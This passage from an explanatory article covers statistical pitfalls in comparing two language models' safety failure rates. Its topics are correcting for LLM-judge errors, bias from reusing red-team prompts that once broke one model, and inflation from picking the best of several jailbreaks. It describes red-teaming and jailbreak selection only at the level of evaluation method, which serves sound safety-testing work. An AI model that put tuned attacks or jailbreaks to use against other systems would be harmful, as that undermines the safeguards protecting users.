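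Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the average of a model's hand labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other responses, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. In the biology example, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, and its intervals mostly excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model, with an interval for the gap between the two values. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing labels is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two models of nearly equal accuracy.

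Precise corrections also need many labels. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. An interval narrower than 10 points then takes about 200 hand labels, even with unlimited judged responses. Harmful responses are also hard to collect from a safe model. If B fails 3.3% of the time, people would have to read about 1,500 of its responses to find 50 harmful ones. But the formula multiplies the uncertainty in TPR by π², so that uncertainty matters little when failures are rare. Most hand labels should therefore go to harmless responses, which are plentiful and are used to estimate the FPR.

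The correction isn't worth the trouble for a set as small as the invented evaluation. People would have to read at least 200 responses to produce the separate labels in the table, but the whole evaluation has only 120. Having people read all 120 instead removes the judge's errors, leaving only human mistakes and disagreements.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that a judged rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If the judge flags no responses to 60 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 4.9% if it catches every failure, but about 24% if it catches only one in five.

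### Prompts that once defeated model A

Red-team sets often contain prompts that someone kept because they drew a harmful response from a model. If that model was A, the set favours B even when the two models are equally safe.

Suppose each model is vulnerable to 200 of 1,000 candidate prompts and fails on each of those half the time, so both have a true failure rate of 10%. Both models are vulnerable to 100 of the same prompts. The evaluator tries every candidate once on A and keeps the ones that make it fail. About 100 remain, and B is vulnerable to about 50 of them.

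| How the evaluator compares the models | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept prompts, using A's original responses | 100% | 25% |
| Kept prompts, running both models again | 50% | 25% |
| Fresh prompts from the same source | 10% | 10% |

Running A again removes the part of the gap that comes from selecting prompts on which A failed by chance. Larsen found that refusals can change between runs, so a prompt that made A fail once may well not do so again. But a 25-point gap remains, because the set includes weaknesses that only A has and none that only B has. With 60 of the kept prompts, we would expect only A to fail on about 22.5 and only B to fail on about 7.5. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.006, even though the two models are equally safe.

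Developers face this problem when they test a new version on prompts that made the old one fail. The results can show whether the known failures are fixed, but the new version may have just as many weaknesses elsewhere. The best solution is to write fresh prompts without trying them on either model. Another is to search for successful prompts against both models with equal effort, combine them, and run both models again. In the example, this would give both models a failure rate of about 37.5%, which overstates each model's rate but creates no false difference between them. Screening prompts on a third model works only if its weaknesses are about as similar to A's as to B's.

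Attacks can be biased in the same way. If an algorithm tunes an attack on A and the evaluator reuses it on B, only A faces an attack designed for it. Picking the best of several jailbreaks also inflates the failure rate if the evaluator uses the same requests to choose the jailbreak and to score it. If 30 jailbreaks each had an independent 10% chance of working on any request, the best of them would work on about 22% of a set of 30 requests. Choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and scoring it on another prevents this inflation.

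### What a paired comparison can still establish

Readers of published results usually can't check whether Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions hold, but an evaluator who runs both models can meet them when asking only whether A fails more often than B on a given kind of prompt in a given test setup. Giving both models the same unselected prompts, the same settings and the same number of tries makes the two rates comparable. If people then check the judge's labels for each model without knowing which model wrote which response, the evaluator can also detect whether the judge's error rates differ between the models. A paired test can then answer the question. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of claim from the broader one that B is safer. Similarly, a treatment with a higher survival rate isn't necessarily better once side effects and cost are considered.

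The narrower answer is often what a developer needs when choosing between two versions of a model. Two versions may also write in similar ways, which makes it more plausible that the judge errs equally often on both, although further safety training can change how a model refuses. Models from different developers need closer checking. If the set is too large for people to read every response, they should read all the flagged responses and a random sample of the unflagged ones from each model. Checking only the flagged responses can't reveal harmful ones that the judge missed.
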